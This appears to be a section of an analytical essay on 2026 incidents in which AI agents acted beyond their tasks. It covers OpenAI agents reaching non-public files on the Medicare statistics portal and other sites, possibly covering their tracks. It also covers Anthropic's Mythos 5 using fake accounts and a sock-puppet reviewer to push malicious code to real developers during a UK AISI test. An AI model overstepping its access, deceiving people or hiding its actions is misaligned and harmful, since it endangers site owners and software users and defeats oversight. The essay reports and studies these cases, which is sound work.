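On 1 October 2026, the digital forensics startup Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 organizations' websites between March and 20 September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) lists the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency, the FBI's crime data site and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among them. Asymmetric says most of the data was public.

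Asymmetric inferred that OpenAI had told the agents to research public health. That fits the searches it found for Australian health and prescription statistics, but not the searches for trade, crime and energy data. The agents were more likely answering factual questions on many subjects. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models were looking up answers and statistics on the Australian sites during an internal evaluation. That fits this reading, though the statement covers only those sites.

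To answer such questions, an agent needs to know very little about an organization beyond which figures it publishes. For example, an agent can take a crime rate from the FBI's site without learning how the FBI works. Most of this activity therefore looks like level 1 on the four-level scale. Asymmetric also found agents looking for files about how websites were set up, and reaching versions of sites that weren't meant for the public. Those files contain some information about an organization's computers, but no statistics. Some of the agents also bypassed limits on their access.

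OpenAI told the Financial Times that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks". This is compatible with Asymmetric's findings, because an agent can do something improper to complete a routine task. "Most" also allows for serious exceptions. OpenAI's statement would still be true if, for example, the agents had behaved improperly on five of the 55 sites.

Outsiders can't determine how serious the exceptions were. Asymmetric used only public data, and no outside experts had confirmed its findings when Smalley wrote. OpenAI's reply suggests that its agents were responsible for much of the activity, but some records were gone, so Asymmetric couldn't tell whether the agents had obtained sensitive data. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, also among the 55, said the agents had accessed no private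 information. The CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic didn't respond to questions.

The missing records don't establish intent either. An Asymmetric co-founder said the agents might have been covering their tracks deliberately, but the firm couldn't rule out that the constraints of a test had caused the behaviour. An agent that deletes a temporary account leaves the same gap in the public record whether it is hiding something or cleaning up. An investigator would need at least the agent's instructions and its reasoning at the time to tell which it was doing.

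OpenAI has much better records, and by October it was using about 7,000 processors to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. This doesn't confirm Asymmetric's figure of 55, because the two lists may overlap only partly.

### The Medicare statistics portal

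The best-documented of OpenAI's cases concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had a web portal where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on 23 November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

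OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI's shorter description, in which the agent accessed "aggregate health statistics and internal file names".

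The statistics could have helped the agent answer its question. The program files and settings describe how the portal works, so they could have helped only by letting the agent reach more data. OpenAI doesn't say in its statements whether the non-public files contained a figure that the public pages lacked, or whether the agent's final answer was correct, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the intrusion helped with the task.

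The agent learned about the portal's files from the portal itself, much as Claude found the server in Monterrey by looking around the utility's network. So the case is weak evidence about how much an agent can learn about an agency from public sources, but better evidence about how to design research tests. If a test grades only the final answer, an agent that takes the right number from a private file scores as well as one that finds it in a published table. Giving credit for reporting that a figure isn't public, as *DeepWeb-Bench* does, would reduce the incentive to use private files. A frozen copy of the web, like the one FutureSearch uses, would have kept the agent away from the real portal.

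The released documents also show how long it took for the news to reach the government.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files on the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
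| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after its team recorded it. The company said it spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner. He called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

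Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor, and Services Australia rated it "low". The agent seems to have done little damage, but an agency that didn't notice this intrusion might not notice a worse one. The government set up a taskforce to review the case, including whether OpenAI had broken the law. It is also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

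Official accounts of the other Australian sites are hard to reconcile. In September, Marles said the agents' dealings with three of them, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. The timeline that Information Age compiled in November lists an attempt by the agent to get non-public data from the same institute. Both accounts can be true if the attempt failed, but "entirely normal" would then understate what the agent did. At the October hearing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

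### A maintainer mistaken for part of a test

The task in OpenAI's Medicare case was ordinary research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead asked its agents to hack, but only inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In each run, the agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

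In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate may not apply elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs weren't fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that agents in other runs had left behind.

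The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the internet for terms associated with the simulated network. Coincidental matches led it to a real open-source project and two developers who had nothing to do with AISI. The agent concluded that the network would automatically download the project's next release, and it expected that malicious code in that release would give it access.

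This was a failure of entity resolution. Suppose the simulated network belonged to Marrowby Biscuits, and the agent found a real recipe program called Marrowby that two strangers had written. The shared name would mean nothing, because the bakery doesn't exist. Yet coincidences like this are easy to find. If an agent searches for 20 distinctive terms, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing in some unrelated project, the chance of at least one match is

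1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The agent then researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It collected their email addresses and reviewed their activity on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. It used a false identity to propose a bug fix that concealed malicious code. A second false account vouched for the fix, and the agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts that a student on GitHub recognized the malware and warned a maintainer. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no resulting harm.

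These actions depended partly on the agent's research. It chose the project entirely because of the false connection to the simulated network. It also needed to understand the project's code to write a believable bug fix, and it needed addresses to send the emails. The rest of its research on the maintainers may have mattered less. Neither AISI's summary nor Gooding's account gives an example of a message that drew on the maintainers' past activity. A useful-looking fix and a favourable second opinion could appeal to the maintainers of almost any project, and a model can learn that from training.

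The case reaches level 4 on the four-level scale in the sense that an action depended on the agent's research. But the information wasn't operational knowledge, because the most important part was wrong. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent would have been no closer to solving the challenge, but the project's real users could have installed malware. That risk came from the agent's inaccurate research, so it differs from the risk that accurate research on an organization can make an attack more effective.

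AISI suspects that its own set-up contributed. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the simulated network, which may have led the agent to look elsewhere. AISI also had not forbidden the agents to use the internet to deceive people. Willison (2026), a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no filters. Those conditions may explain why the agents reached the internet, but AISI had not anticipated such severe deception, and in some runs agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

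### What the agent believed

Whether the agent knew that the maintainers were real affects how its deception should be judged. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". Even so, the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI calls the evidence mixed and can't say when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

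Anthropic has since judged the behaviour severe. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes it as serious overreach and dishonesty, and *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling a developer, in protest, "I don't think your warning is fair." The dishonesty is hard to dispute, since the agent knew what its code did and that its second account wasn't an independent reviewer. But an agent could write the same message to someone it took for a character in an exercise, so the message doesn't show whether it believed the developer was real.

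Outside evidence for the exchange comes from Reuters, which checked it against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The student saw the agent's public messages as they appeared and worked out that the code was malicious, but he thought he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. AISI could review all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, some with the model's reasoning, but remained unsure what the agent had believed. By contrast, Asymmetric had only public traces of OpenAI's agents.
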